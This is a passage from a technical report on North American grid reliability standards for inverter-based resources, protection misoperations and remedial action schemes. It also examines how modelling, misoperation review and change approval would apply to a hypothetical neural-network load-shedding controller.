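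FERC required generic models wherever neighbouring companies combine their grid models. When a simulation with thousands of components fails to reach a solution, planners have to open the faulty component's model and correct it, which they may not be able to do if the code is compiled. A company may still use user-defined models to study its own grid. FERC declined to require EMT models at that stage, since nobody uses them to build models of a whole interconnection.

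This rule made sense for combined models, but it would not have prevented the surprise at Odessa, where 16 of the 18 solar plants already had generic models. In a presentation for NERC, Quint proposed using both generic and user-defined models. Engineers would check the user-defined model against the EMT model, then the generic model against the user-defined one, and explain every difference. Planners would then at least know which trips the generic model leaves out.

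### The modelling standards approved in 2026

NERC filed the main modelling standards on 4 November 2025. FERC approved them on 19 February 2026, according to Texas RE's *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* (2026).

| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| MOD-026-2 | Owners of generators and certain transmission equipment verify and validate their models, and supply EMT models for IBRs |
| MOD-032-2 | Planners specify the modelling data they need, and owners and other companies provide it |
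| MOD-033-3 | Planning coordinators compare their grid model with the grid's actual behaviour at least every 24 months |

FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) also adopts definitions of verification, which means checking a model against the equipment's design documents and settings, and validation, which means comparing the model's simulated response with measurements. Verification would miss a hard-coded limit left out of the documents, and validation would find it only if the recorded disturbance was severe enough to trigger it.

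MOD-032-2 allows generic models, user-defined models or both. This seems looser than Order No. 901, which called for only generic models to be used in combined grid models, but FERC approved the standard without discussing the difference.

The main dispute concerned older plants. MOD-026-2 does not require the owner of a plant that was operating before the standard took effect to supply an EMT model if the manufacturer no longer supports one. Six grid operators, including ERCOT and PJM, objected that this passes the problem to planners, who know less about the equipment than its owner does. NERC replied that an owner without the manufacturer's help would have to build a model by deliberately stressing the plant, which could endanger the grid. Planners could instead use a generic EMT model with settings from a similar plant.

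FERC agreed with NERC but requires the owner to document that the manufacturer's support has ended. The grid operators' concern was still reasonable, since Odessa showed that a plausible model can omit the setting that matters. The owner of a new plant could avoid the problem by having the manufacturer deposit the code with a third party, who would release it if support ended.

In Australia, AEMO also requires detailed plant models and their validation against site measurements. This makes errors easier to trace than under MOD-033-3, which compares a model of the whole grid with its measured behavior, so one plant's error can cancel out another's. MOD-026-2 brings North American practice closer to Australia's, except for the older plants it exempts. PJM, whose earlier guidance accepted only generic models for model verification, now wants EMT models as well.

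### Requiring plants to stay connected

A regulator can also directly require a plant to behave in a certain way. The earlier standard, PRC-024-3, had a "no trip zone" of voltages and frequencies, but auditors judged compliance from documents showing that relay settings lay outside it. Plants passed the audit and still tripped inside the zone. Several owners told NERC and Texas RE that they had chosen their settings for compliance and could not identify which equipment the settings protected.

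FERC (2025) approved PRC-029-1, a replacement standard for IBRs, in July 2025. An IBR must stay connected and keep exchanging current with the grid while voltage and frequency remain within specified zones and frequency changes by no more than 5 Hz per second. It may disconnect if necessary to clear a fault, or if voltage is too high relative to frequency. The limits on the ratio of voltage to frequency are the same as in the simulations for load shedding.

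Plants already in service can get an exemption if they would need new hardware to comply, so a limit that exists only in software should not qualify. Owners have 12 months to apply, and the exemption ends when they replace the hardware. FERC ordered NERC to report, 18 months after applications close, how many plants and megawatts are exempt and why. It also told NERC to consider the long delay between choosing an IBR's design and putting the plant into service, according to NERC's *Statement on FERC July Open Meeting*.

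Two related standards supply evidence. PRC-028-1 requires owners to install disturbance recorders by 2030, and PRC-030-1 requires them to investigate unexpected changes in output.

PRC-029-1 would apply to an inverter with a learned controller as it does to any other. The inverter's owner would have more trouble showing beforehand that the plant will stay connected throughout the ride-through zone, because there may be no trip setting for an engineer to read.

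### Data centres

Large customers can disconnect just as suddenly. On 22 July 2026, data centres in Northern Virginia tripped offline, removing 3.8 GW of load in the largest such event in PJM's history, according to *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026). The lost load was about 1.5 times the generation lost at Odessa in 2022. When grid voltage dips, a data centre can switch to batteries and backup generators. The grid then has too much generation, and its frequency and voltage rise. Planners who do not know the switching settings cannot predict how many data centres will disconnect at once.

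Six days before the event, Patel (2026) reported in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* that FERC had directed NERC to file mandatory standards for data centres and similar customers. NERC also issued a Level 3 alert, the most urgent of its three levels, in 2026. NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November, and PJM filed its own separately, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

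The draft that went to NERC's board covered computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). Size is an imperfect measure of the risk, because ten 40 MW data centres with identical power supplies could drop 400 MW at the same moment, though each is below the threshold.

### Checking a model against a recorded disturbance

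For example, a 100 MW solar plant might be producing 80 MW when a distant short circuit lowers its voltage to 70% of normal for three cycles. An engineer can use the event to validate the plant's model in four steps.

1. Collect the recording. It should include voltage, frequency and power at the plant's connection point, with enough samples per cycle to show brief spikes.
2. Replay the event. The engineer sets the model to 80 MW, with the same control settings as the plant, and feeds it the recorded voltage and frequency.
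3. Compare the model's power output with the measured output.
4. Judge the difference against a tolerance chosen beforehand, here 10% of the output before the fault, or 8 MW.

| Time after the fault began | Measured | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 80 MW | 80 MW | 0 MW |
| 0.05 seconds | 30 MW | 35 MW | 5 MW |
| 0.5 seconds | 52 MW | 76 MW | 24 MW |
| 5 seconds | 56 MW | 80 MW | 24 MW |
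| 6 minutes | 80 MW | 80 MW | 0 MW |

The model fails, and the lasting gap of 24 MW suggests that 30% of the inverters tripped and that the model lacks whatever tripped them. Those inverters restarted a few minutes later, which fits the default restart time of about five minutes that NERC and Texas RE found at many plants. NERC's *Consideration of FERC Order 901 Directives* (2025) explains that MOD-026-2 requires the owner to address the discrepancy if the transmission planner reports it. In practice, the owner would ask the manufacturer which protection operated.

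A model can meet a tolerance on average error and still miss a serious event. Suppose an 80 MW plant's output drops to zero for 0.3 seconds and the model shows no drop. Averaged over ten seconds, the error is only 2.4 MW, within the 8 MW tolerance. But if fifty such plants did the same, the grid would lose 4,000 MW for 0.3 seconds. The engineer should therefore also limit the error at each moment, and check separately whether the model shows the same trips as the plant. NERC's definition of validation does not include a numerical tolerance, so two planners could reach different verdicts on the same model.

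The corrected model should then also match a second recording, because an engineer can adjust almost any model until it matches one event, perhaps for the wrong reason. Replay also cannot reveal instability between the plant and the grid, because the recorded voltage is fixed and the model's output cannot affect it. A real plant's output changes the voltage, which in turn changes the plant's response. Testing for this instability requires a simulation that includes the surrounding grid.

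### A sealed copy of a learned controller

A reliability coordinator could test the hypothetical load-shedding controller in the same way. The utility would supply a sealed, runnable copy, which the coordinator would connect to its own grid model. The coordinator, rather than the vendor's developers, would choose which faults to simulate, and the vendor would not have to disclose the controller's weights.

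MOD-026-2 would not require such a copy, because it covers generators and certain transmission equipment, not a utility's load-shedding controller. The coordinator could still ask for a copy in its review under PRC-012-2. MOD-026-2 would cover a battery whose inverters ran a trained neural network.

The copy would have to include everything that affects the output. At Odessa, the missing parts were protective limits outside the main control loops. In the invented controller, they could be the checks on incoming measurements, the 250 MW cap or the fallback to the old logic table. The utility could show that the copy matches the installed software by comparing the two files' digital fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if any part of the file does. The coordinator should still compare the copy's output with field recordings, because identical files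 can behave differently if the installed one receives delayed or faulty data.

Test results cover only the cases someone runs. Disclosing conventional inverter code would supply the missing information, because an engineer could read the voltage at which the inverter trips. Disclosing a trained neural network would reveal much less, because even its maker may not be able to tell the trip voltage from the weights.

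The weights would still be useful to a reviewer. Suppose the controller sheds 400 MW needlessly in one in a million realistic conditions. A reviewer with a sealed copy can only try one input after another, and a test of 50,000 randomly chosen conditions has about a 95% chance of missing the fault. With the weights, software can search for the inputs that cause the most shedding, or prove that no input within a certain range causes any, as in the earlier example with two voltages.

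When a wrong action could black out a city, the coordinator may as well ask for the weights rather than a sealed copy, since it has to keep either one confidential. A vendor might object that weights are easier to steal than ordinary code is to copy, because anyone who has them can run the whole controller without understanding it. But a competitor with a sealed copy could query it millions of times and train an imitation on the answers.

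Modelling a whole interconnection is also difficult because generic libraries have no standard model of a trained neural network. Planners could fit a simple model to the neural network's behaviour, but it would be reliable only near the conditions they used to fit it. The division of work suggested earlier for batteries would avoid this problem, because a generic model can represent the conventional controller that responds to the grid.

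## Finding, reporting and correcting wrong operations

Some faults in a control appear only when it acts on the real grid, however carefully planners model it. North American owners then follow PRC-004 for protection systems (relays and their wiring, batteries and communications) or PRC-012-2 for remedial action schemes (RAS), which PRC-004 excludes.

### What counts as a misoperation

NERC's *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction* (PRC-004-6) has been in force in the United States since April 2021. Its guidance defines six kinds of misoperation. Protection can fail to trip, trip too slowly or trip unnecessarily, and each can happen with or without a fault on the grid.

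| | During a fault | Without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to trip | A transformer's protection ignores a short circuit inside it | A generator loses its magnetic field and stays connected |
| Slow trip | A line's relay acts so late that a neighbouring line trips too | Protection acts so late in a power swing that other equipment trips |
| Unnecessary trip | A healthy line trips because a blocking signal never arrived | A line trips in normal operation because a relay broke |

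NERC judges all the protection on a piece of equipment together. Suppose a line has two fast relay schemes and a slow backup. If both fast schemes fail but the backup clears the fault before anything else trips, NERC does not count a misoperation. The count therefore reflects what happened to the grid, but it misses failures that backup equipment covered. It also leaves out trips that staff cause while testing on site.

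### From a breaker trip to a repair plan

A review under PRC-004 starts when a protection system opens a circuit breaker, or when an operator opens one by hand because the protection failed. The breaker's owner has 120 days to decide whether its own equipment misoperated. An owner who is unsure can record a misoperation and keep investigating. If another company owns part of the protection and may be responsible, the breaker's owner must notify it within the same 120 days. That company then has at least 60 days to check its own part.

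Once an owner finds a cause, it has 60 days to write a corrective action plan (CAP) and evaluate whether its other protection systems need the same correction. It can instead declare that a correction is beyond its control or would not improve reliability. For example, making a relay less sensitive might prevent one kind of false trip but stop the relay from working during power oscillations. NERC expects owners to use such declarations sparingly.

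The 60 days start only when the owner finds a cause, so an owner who never finds one never has to write a plan. The previous version of PRC-004 also required at least one investigative step every two calendar quarters until the owner found the cause or declared that it could not, but NERC has since retired that requirement. This seldom matters when a technician can open a relay and find a failed capacitor, but the cause of a trained neural network's mistake may be much harder to find.

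### Four questions after every RAS operation

Under PRC-012-2, the owner of a RAS must analyse every operation, including correct ones, and every failure to operate when expected. The analysis has to answer four questions:

- Did grid conditions appropriately trigger the scheme?
- Did the scheme respond as designed?
- Did it solve the problem it was meant to solve?
- Did it cause any unintended or harmful response from the grid?

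| | Protection systems (PRC-004-6) | Remedial action schemes (PRC-012-2) |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the review | A breaker operation | Any operation, or a failure to operate when expected |
| Time to analyse | 120 days | 120 days, or as agreed with the reliability coordinator |
| Who must receive the findings | Other owners, in some cases | The reliability coordinator, if there is a deficiency |
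| Time to write a plan | 60 days after finding a cause | Six full calendar months after reporting a deficiency |
| Check of the owner's other equipment | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for finishing the work | The owner's own timetable | The owner's own timetable |

The RAS procedure can be slow. If a scheme sheds load wrongly on 10 June, its owner has until 8 October to report the deficiency and until the end of April to submit a plan. The standard does not require the owner to switch the scheme off in the meantime. The reliability coordinator or transmission operator may restrict power flows until the owner corrects the problem, and NERC expects the cost of those restrictions to speed up the repair.

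The procedure also misses some failures. Texas RE's *Regional Criteria For Analysis, Mitigation and Reporting of Transmission and Generation Protection* (2018), written under earlier standards, lists six kinds of RAS misoperation, including failure to arm and failure to reset. If a scheme fails to arm on a day when no line trips, it has neither operated nor failed to operate when expected, so PRC-012-2 requires no analysis. An owner could include arming failures in its own reviews, because the scheme would not have worked if a line had tripped.

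Load-shedding relays can fall outside both procedures. PRC-004 covers them only if they are meant to trip part of the main grid, so a relay that needlessly disconnects a neighbourhood feeder may go unreviewed. Texas RE also collects reports on load-shedding relays below 100 kV under its procedure, though NERC cannot enforce that part.

### A needless trip, from fault record to new firmware

The example below applies today's PRC-004 deadlines to a needless trip in 2014. The events before 4 June and the date of the manufacturer's reply are invented. The other dates come from an example in NERC's guidance.

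| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Lightning strikes line 1, and its relays trip it correctly. A relay on line 2, which has no fault, trips that line too. |
| 13 May to 3 June | An engineer studies the fault recording. Current in line 2 peaked at 1,800 amperes, but its relay should trip only above 2,500. The settings and wiring are correct. |
| 4 June | The owner sends the recording to the relay's manufacturer. |
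| 20 June | The manufacturer finds a bug in version 2 of the firmware and recommends version 3. |
| 12 August | The owner installs version 3. |
| 23 September | The owner has updated nine of the twelve relays it identified with version 2. |
| 10 November | The last three relays receive version 3.01, a later update, and the plan is complete. |

This was an unnecessary trip during a fault. The owner had until 9 September to identify the misoperation. The manufacturer's reply established the cause, so the plan and the check of other relays were due by 19 August. NERC's example sets targets of 1 October for the first installation and 31 December for the twelve relays, and the owner met both.

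The last three relays ran the faulty firmware for nearly five months after the manufacturer found the bug. PRC-004 allows this delay. The owner could at least find every affected relay by its firmware version number, and the manufacturer could find the error in the code.

### How to read the misoperation rate

Companies report operations and misoperations through NERC's Misoperation Information Data Analysis System (MIDAS). ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025), from the regional body for the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic, gives the formula:

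misoperation rate = misoperations / protection system operations × 100%

In the last quarter of 2025, WECC counted 53 misoperations and 1,223 operations in western North America, a rate of 4.3%. The table shows the 2024 counts from NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) and the rates calculated from them.

| Region | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwest (MRO) | 3,107 | 191 | 6.1% |
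| Northeast (NPCC) | 1,559 | 191 | 12.3% |
| Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic (RF) | 1,843 | 134 | 7.3% |
| Southeast (SERC) | 5,703 | 250 | 4.4% |
| Texas (Texas RE) | 2,460 | 106 | 4.3% |
| West (WECC) | 4,698 | 213 | 4.5% |
| All regions | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

The overall misoperation rate was 6.4% in 2020, and the 2024 count was the lowest in five years. Bernhagen reports in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* that the Midwest's 2024 rate was its lowest in six years, and that the regional body projected a similar rate for 2025.

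The misoperation rate can rise even if relays work no worse, because most correct operations respond to faults and a year with fewer faults has a smaller denominator. Operations in the Northeast fell from 1,752 in 2023 to 1,559 in 2024. If misoperations had stayed at 145, the rate would still have risen from 8.3% to 9.3%, but they increased to 191. NERC attributes part of the increase to flooding and to one company's change in reporting criteria. Some equipment also misoperated repeatedly before its owner had completed the corrective action plan.

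The rate also counts all misoperations equally. Needless trips are by far the most common kind, according to *NERC MISOPS*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study. Six of the 53 western cases were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault. These are more dangerous than needless trips because the fault stays on the grid until more distant protection clears it. Six was more than usual for a quarter, but WECC still rated the indicator green because the overall rate was low.

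NERC also scores the likely impact of each misoperation from about 0.3 to 1, based on voltage, equipment, cause and type. An unknown cause raises the score because the problem is more likely to recur. Misoperations were involved in 34 of the 60 transmission events that NERC analysed for 2024, compared with 46 of 70 in 2023.

Incorrect settings and failed relays are the most common causes of misoperations across the continent. In the western quarter, incorrect settings caused 17 misoperations, relay failures 11 and mistakes left behind by staff 10. A typical staff mistake is leaving a test switch open after maintenance. NERC (2026) planned to publish its first annual report by the end of 2026, with a closer look at events that protection engineers can learn from.

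NERC's tables give no separate rate of wrong operations for remedial action schemes, and such a rate would be hard to interpret. If a region's schemes operated 40 times in a year and two operations were wrong, the observed rate would be 5%, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 17%. The schemes also differ so much that an average would reveal little about any one of them.

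For the invented controller, the rate of wrong operations would depend on what counts as an operation. Even a thousand wrong decisions a year would look negligible if every decision counts, but there may be one operation a year or none if only load shedding counts. A full analysis of each operation is more useful than the rate.

### Failures that open no breaker

Inverters can cut a plant's output without opening a breaker on the main grid, so a PRC-004 review may never start. Solar plants did this in the 2021 Odessa disturbance. PRC-004 also excludes the protection of individual inverters if a misoperation affects no more than 75 MVA, roughly 75 MW. PRC-030-1 fills much of this gap because it applies when an inverter-based plant's output changes unexpectedly. The plant's owner then has to investigate and correct any problem it finds, whether the cause was a relay, a control loop or an undocumented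 setting.

Neither standard applies to large customers. The American Public Power Association (2026), summarising NERC's 2026 State of Reliability, reports that data centres twice cut their demand by more than 1,000 MW in 2025.

European grid operators classify incidents by their effect on the grid, using ENTSO-E's scale from 0 for an anomaly to 3 for a blackout such as the one in Spain and Portugal. The scale helps determine how closely an incident should be investigated, and the most serious ones go to an expert panel. But a relay that trips wrongly on a quiet day may do too little damage to rank high, even if the same error could cause a blackout on a busy day. PRC-004 would require a review in both cases.

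### Did the learned controller respond as designed?

Suppose the invented controller, with its 250 MW cap, sheds 180 MW on a hot afternoon after one line fails. About 90,000 homes lose power, and the city's voltage returns to normal.

If the old logic table had done this, an engineer could have identified the error in minutes, because the table sheds load only when two lines trip. The neural network has no such rule, and if its weights count as its design, anything it does is "as designed". The shedding also appears to have solved the problem, although the voltage might have recovered without it. The utility could therefore answer all four questions favourably and report no deficiency.

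To prevent this, the utility and the reliability coordinator should agree, before the controller enters service, on what to compare its actions with. Three comparisons would work well together.

| Comparison | Result in this case | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay: run the recorded measurements through a copy of the controller | The copy also sheds 180 MW, so the server and software worked | Whether shedding 180 MW was right |
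| Bounds: check the action against fixed limits | The action passes, because it is under 250 MW and several voltages were low | Whether a permitted action was sensible |
| Reference: calculate how much shedding the city needed | The action fails, because the city needed none | Errors in the grid model behind the calculation |

Replay requires a record of every measurement as the controller received it, including late and faulty ones. At ten readings a second, 72 measurements produce about 62 million numbers a day, or 250 megabytes at four bytes each. A 120-day record would take about 30 gigabytes, so storage is not an obstacle. If the copy had shed no load, the engineers would look for a hardware fault, a timing problem or a different software version.

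Misoperations are easiest to identify when the agreement sets bounds on the controller's actions. It could state that the controller must never shed load while all 60 voltages are above 95% of normal, and must shed at least 150 MW if ten or more stay below 80% for half a second. Breaking either rule would be a misoperation. Bounds cannot be used to judge whether a decision that breaks neither rule was good or poor.

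The utility could use a conventional optimiser for the reference, since it is too slow for an emergency but fast enough for a 120-day analysis. The engineers would first check that the grid model reproduces the recorded voltages when 180 MW is shed. They would then repeat the simulation without the shedding, perhaps 200 times with different numbers of air conditioners running, because the controller could not have known the exact number.

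If the voltage recovers in all 200 runs, the shedding was a mistake. If it collapses in 40, the shedding was a reasonable precaution, even if the city's voltage would have recovered without it that afternoon. The agreement should state in advance how many collapses would justify shedding. Otherwise, the owner could choose a number after the event that excuses the operation.

The same comparisons would help to identify failures to act. If two lines trip at high imports and a scheme that uses the logic table does nothing, it has clearly failed. But if the neural network does nothing and the voltage barely recovers, nobody may think to start a review. The utility could run the reference calculation after every serious voltage dip and investigate any large disagreement. Near misses would supply evidence much sooner than emergencies, which are rare.

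### Correcting a mistake in training

An engineer who finds a wrong threshold in a logic table can change one number and know what the change will do. When a neural network makes a mistake, engineers have to find out what in its training caused it. They can start by repeating the event in the training simulator, with the same 180 MW shed.

| Finding | Likely cause | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated voltage recovers more slowly than the recorded voltage | The grid model exaggerates the danger | Correct the model and retrain |
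| The simulator matches the recording, but training included few similar cases | Missing scenarios | Add a range of similar cases and retrain |
| The simulator matches, and training included many similar cases | Too small a penalty for needless shedding, or too little training | Change the reward function or train for longer |

The developers could create 1,000 variations of the recorded event with different demand, faults and line flows, train the neural network on 800 and keep 200 for testing. If they added only the recorded event to the training set, the network might learn to handle that event but repeat the mistake under different conditions.

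They should also repeat the original 50,000 tests, because retraining can change decisions that were already correct. Suppose the new network handles all 200 held-back cases but sheds too little in 30 of the original tests that the old one passed. Those 30 are only 0.06% of the original tests, but any of these errors could cause a blackout. The plan should therefore list every test in which the new network does worse than the old one.

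All this could take months, so the city needs protection in the meantime. The utility could return the old logic table to service and reduce imports if necessary. It could also add a conventional rule that blocks shedding after the loss of a single line unless voltages fall below a set level. An engineer can check such a rule, but it needs its own tests because it might block necessary shedding in another situation. A retrained network or a new rule may also need the coordinator's approval before it enters service.

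Engineers may never find a convincing cause for a mistake by a learned controller or relay program. PRC-012-2 handles this better than PRC-004 because it would give the controller's owner six months from the report of a deficiency to submit a plan, even if nobody could explain the mistake. If the owner cannot show that retraining removes the problem, the plan could permanently restrict the controller or retire it. Under PRC-004, the owner of a relay with a learned program could avoid submitting a plan for as long as the cause remained unknown.

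Texas RE's cause code "incorrect settings" includes errors that come from modelling, so it could cover a faulty training simulator. A poorly chosen reward function fits the codes less clearly and might be recorded as a logic error, a design error or "other". Regulators who want to compare learned controllers would need separate codes for the grid model, the training scenarios and the reward function.

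When checking other equipment, owners would also need to look beyond identical copies. In the firmware example, the owner searched for relays with version 2, but a faulty grid model could have affected every neural network trained on it, even if their weights differ. PRC-004 requires owners to check only their own protection systems, and PRC-012-2 requires no such check, so a utility could correct its controller while another company kept using one with the same flaw. A coordinator could reduce this risk by requiring vendors to record which simulator and scenarios they used for each controller, and to notify every affected customer when they find a mistake.

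## Re-testing schemes in service and re-approving changed ones

A remedial action scheme (RAS) can become unsafe even if nobody alters it, because a part may fail unnoticed or the grid around the scheme may change. PRC-012-2 therefore sets periodic duties for schemes in service. It also requires new approval when an owner changes how a scheme works or retires it.

### Periodic duties

The first deadlines for existing schemes come from Coyne (2026), in *Standards Update*, except the 2033 date, which follows from the twelve-year interval.

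| Duty | Who does it | How often | First due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate each scheme against the present grid (R4) | Planning coordinator | Every five full calendar years | 1 January 2026 |
| Test that the scheme works (R8) | Owner | Every six full calendar years, or twelve for limited impact schemes | 1 January 2027, or 2033 for limited impact schemes |
| Update the database of schemes (R9) | Reliability coordinator | Every twelve full calendar months | 1 January 2022 |

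Read literally, a full calendar year runs from January to December, so the intervals can be longer than they seem. An owner who tests a scheme in March 2027 would have until the end of 2033, nearly seven years, to test it again.

Every five years, the planning coordinator runs simulations to check whether the scheme still solves the problem it was built for and whether it interferes with other controls. The coordinator also repeats the two tests for a faulty component or, for a limited impact scheme, checks that it still qualifies for that status. Growth in demand alone can change the results. If demand at the twelve substations in the utility's old logic table grew by 3% a year, the load shed under that table would rise from 400 MW to about 464 MW after five years.

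NERC relies on the original review and the functional tests to check the equipment, and the evaluation does not include another inspection. If the evaluation or a test reveals a deficiency, the owner has six months to submit a corrective action plan.

### Testing by segments

A functional test feeds known inputs to the scheme, with its in-service settings and logic, and checks that it takes the right action in time. An end-to-end test would be the most convincing, but it may be impractical if it means disconnecting customers, so owners may test a scheme in segments.

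In NERC's example, a relay measures the flow on a line and sends the reading to a programmable controller. The tester checks that the controller receives the reading, processes it correctly and produces the right output. The tester does not have to check the relay's accuracy, because a separate maintenance standard, PRC-005, covers it. The owner should also add up the times measured in each segment, since a scheme could pass every segment test and still be too slow overall.

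When a scheme operates correctly in a real event, that operation can replace a test of the segments that took part. It is good evidence that they work, because the scheme detected the event and opened breakers carrying load. Suppose a scheme covers twelve substations and correctly sheds load at seven of them in August 2029. The six-year test interval restarts for those seven trip circuits, but the owner still has to test the other five by their original deadlines. The operation also does not test whether the scheme would stay idle when it should.

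Some regions used to require tests every year or two. NERC chose longer intervals to balance the cost of testing against the risk of hidden failures.

### What counts as a functional modification

An owner needs the reliability coordinator's approval before putting a functionally modified scheme into service. PRC-012-2 lists five kinds of functional modification:

- a change to the grid conditions or contingencies the scheme monitors
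- a change to the actions it is designed to take
- a change to its hardware, other than replacement in kind
- a change to its logic, other than correcting existing errors
- a change to its level of redundancy

NERC's examples show where the boundary lies.

| Change | New approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The arming level falls from 500 to 450 MW | No | Only a level changes |
| The load-shedding trigger rises from 1,000 to 1,100 amperes | No | Only a level changes |
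| A modern SEL-451 relay replaces an old CO-11 and uses only the same functions | No | The replacement is in kind |
| The owner uses the SEL-451 to add new logic | Yes | The scheme can now do something new |
| A new connection splits one of two monitored lines, so the scheme has to monitor three | Yes | The inputs and the logic both change |

The coordinator reviews only the modification, which keeps the review of a small change short. The owner must also summarise what the scheme already does.

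The exemption for changes to levels has no size limit. An owner could lower the arming level from 500 to 100 MW without approval if nothing else in the scheme had to change. The scheme would then be armed, and exposed to false triggers, for many more hours. A cautious owner would still tell the coordinator about a change that large.

### Plant controls and firmware

Solar, wind and battery plants come under a different standard, FAC-002, which requires planners to study new connections to the grid and certain changes to existing ones. Earlier versions applied to "materially modifying" a connection but did not specify who decided what was material. FERC approved the current version, FAC-002-4, in *Order Approving Reliability Standards FAC-001-4 and FAC-002-4* (2022), and it took effect in January 2024. It uses the term "qualified change" and requires each planning coordinator to publish a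 definition.

NERC's draft *Implementation Guidance for FAC-002-4* (2022) gives sample definitions of a qualified change. One is replacing at least 10% of a plant's inverters with a different kind. Another is any change to control settings that alters when the plant stops feeding current into the grid or how it supports voltage or frequency. *California ISO Qualified Change Definition* (Johnson, 2024) applies the second definition to the plant controller's firmware as well as its settings. California also counts changes to under-frequency load-shedding settings, whereas under PRC-012-2 the owner of a RAS can change a trigger level without approval.

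In Texas, ERCOT screens a change before deciding whether it is a qualified change. *Section 5* (2026) of ERCOT's planning guide requires the owner of an inverter-based plant to submit any change to controls or equipment that affects the plant's dynamic response. The owner runs standard tests on models of the plant with and without the change and overlays the results. ERCOT can then accept the change, reject it, ask the transmission company for a limited stability study, or require a new interconnection request. *ERCOT Region FAC-002-4 Qualified Change Definition* (Yan, 2026) refers to the same part of the guide, so a control change becomes a qualified change only if the screening shows that it needs further study.

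ERCOT normally answers within ten business days but can take another twenty. A stability study can take up to 90 more days and is followed by a second review as long as the first. The whole process can take about six months. If the change would correct a known performance problem, ERCOT may let the owner make it temporarily before the review.

Australia also judges a change mainly by its effect. AEMO's *NER 5.3.9 Process Guideline* (2025) applies to changes to equipment, control settings or firmware that affect a plant's performance against the technical rules, or that harm the network or its other users. Changes to some listed equipment are covered automatically. The owner may need approval even for an improvement, because AEMO has to keep its grid models accurate. The owner doesn't have to give notice of replacing worn solar panels with equivalent ones, or of an automatic change of control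 mode that AEMO and the network company have already accepted.

AEMO's *NER change mechanisms for generating systems and integrated resource systems* (2025) describes a separate route for settings that a plant needs to keep meeting its existing performance standards. AEMO and the network company must still approve those settings. Firmware that affects performance goes through the full alteration process.

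| | Remedial action schemes, PRC-012-2 | Inverter-based plants in Texas | Generating plants in Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | The part of the scheme that changes | The effect on the plant's response | The effect on performance, the network or its users |
| Main evidence | Description of the scheme before and after | Model tests before and after | Studies agreed with AEMO and the network company |
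| Time allowed | Four months, or as agreed | Up to about six months with a stability study | As planned by the parties |

An owner can install an approved change incorrectly. ESIG's *November 25 2025 Meeting Recap* (2025), from an association of grid engineers, describes a plant where an inconsistent rollout left one set of inverters with different settings from the rest. The plant's own checks found the mistake quickly. In Texas, owners must verify a plant's settings within 30 days of a change, and at least once every ten years.

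FAC-002-5, a revision of the American standard, went to an initial ballot in November 2025, according to Coyne. NERC's *2022-04 EMT Modeling Webinar* (2025) explains that the revision would have planners run detailed EMT studies where necessary. Coyne's August 2026 list of standards with future effective dates did not include FAC-002-5.

### Why "same logic, new setting" breaks down

In a conventional relay, the logic is a program and the settings are the numbers it uses. Lowering an arming level from 500 to 450 MW changes the scheme's behaviour only when the flow is between those figures, so an engineer knows which flows to check.

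A neural network's program does little more than multiply, add and compare, and everything specific to load shedding is in the weights. If the weights count as settings, the utility could replace the hypothetical controller's entire behaviour without approval. If they count as logic, the utility would need approval for even the slightest retraining, unless the retraining only corrected an error.

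The size of the change in the weights is a poor guide to its effect. The small network described earlier, which reads two voltages as fractions of normal, sheds

2,000 · max(0, 0.92 − 0.5·v1 − 0.5·v2) MW

Retraining might turn this into

2,000 · max(0, 0.94 − 0.48·v1 − 0.48·v2) MW

No number in the brackets has changed by more than 4%. But when both voltages are 0.95, the old version sheds nothing and the new one sheds 2,000 × 0.028, or 56 MW. A proof that the old version never sheds load with both voltages at 0.95 or above would therefore not hold for the new one.

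Large changes can also have no effect. If a program swaps two of a network's internal units along with all their connections, many weights move to new places in the file but the output stays the same.

A reviewer should therefore compare what the two versions do, as ERCOT does with plant models. If the utility runs both on the same 50,000 simulated faults and their decisions differ by more than 10 MW in 900 of them, the reviewer can concentrate on those 900. The utility should also run both versions on a year of recorded measurements to look for needless trips when the grid has no fault. The comparison may still miss differences in conditions that neither the simulations nor the recordings include.

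### Four ways a learned controller can change

Retraining a controller on new data may leave its inputs, hardware and permitted actions the same, so the need for approval depends on whether its logic has changed. The exemption for correcting errors makes this harder to decide, because the owner of a controller that once shed 180 MW needlessly could describe retraining as correcting that error. But retraining can also cause wrong decisions in cases the controller used to handle correctly, so the exemption should apply only if the owner can show that the rest of the controller's behaviour is unchanged, which will seldom be possible.

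Adding a seventy-third measurement to the controller's inputs needs approval because it is like monitoring a third line. Replacing a meter with an equivalent one does not need approval, but the owner should still test the controller with the new meter, because a neural network may respond to small differences in noise or delay that would not affect a simple threshold.

A vendor may update the software that runs a model without changing the model's weights. The update could still alter a decision close to a threshold, because even adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. The owner can replay the same stored measurements before and after the update and compare the outputs. The contract should also bar the vendor from installing updates on its own, since the owner is responsible for getting approval. If the scheme has two servers, the owner has to check both, or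 they may end up running different versions.

A controller that learns continuously, updating its weights every night, would produce about 120 new versions during a four-month review, so the coordinator would approve a version that had gone out of service months earlier. Continuous learning is incompatible with PRC-012-2 if each update counts as a functional modification. If updates do not count, the approval soon means very little, because the coordinator has not reviewed the version in service.

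### Periodic checks on a learned controller

The functional test suits a controller with frozen weights. At approval, the utility could store several thousand sets of measurements with the controller's response to each. Six years later, it would replay the measurements on the installed equipment and check that the responses match. As with a replay after a real operation, a match would show only that the equipment runs the approved network correctly.

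Testing by segments is useful after retraining, because the meters, communication channels and breakers have not changed and can keep their existing test dates. Only the segment that makes the decision needs a new test. A correct operation by the previous version should not count as a test of that segment, although PRC-012-2 has no rule about versions.

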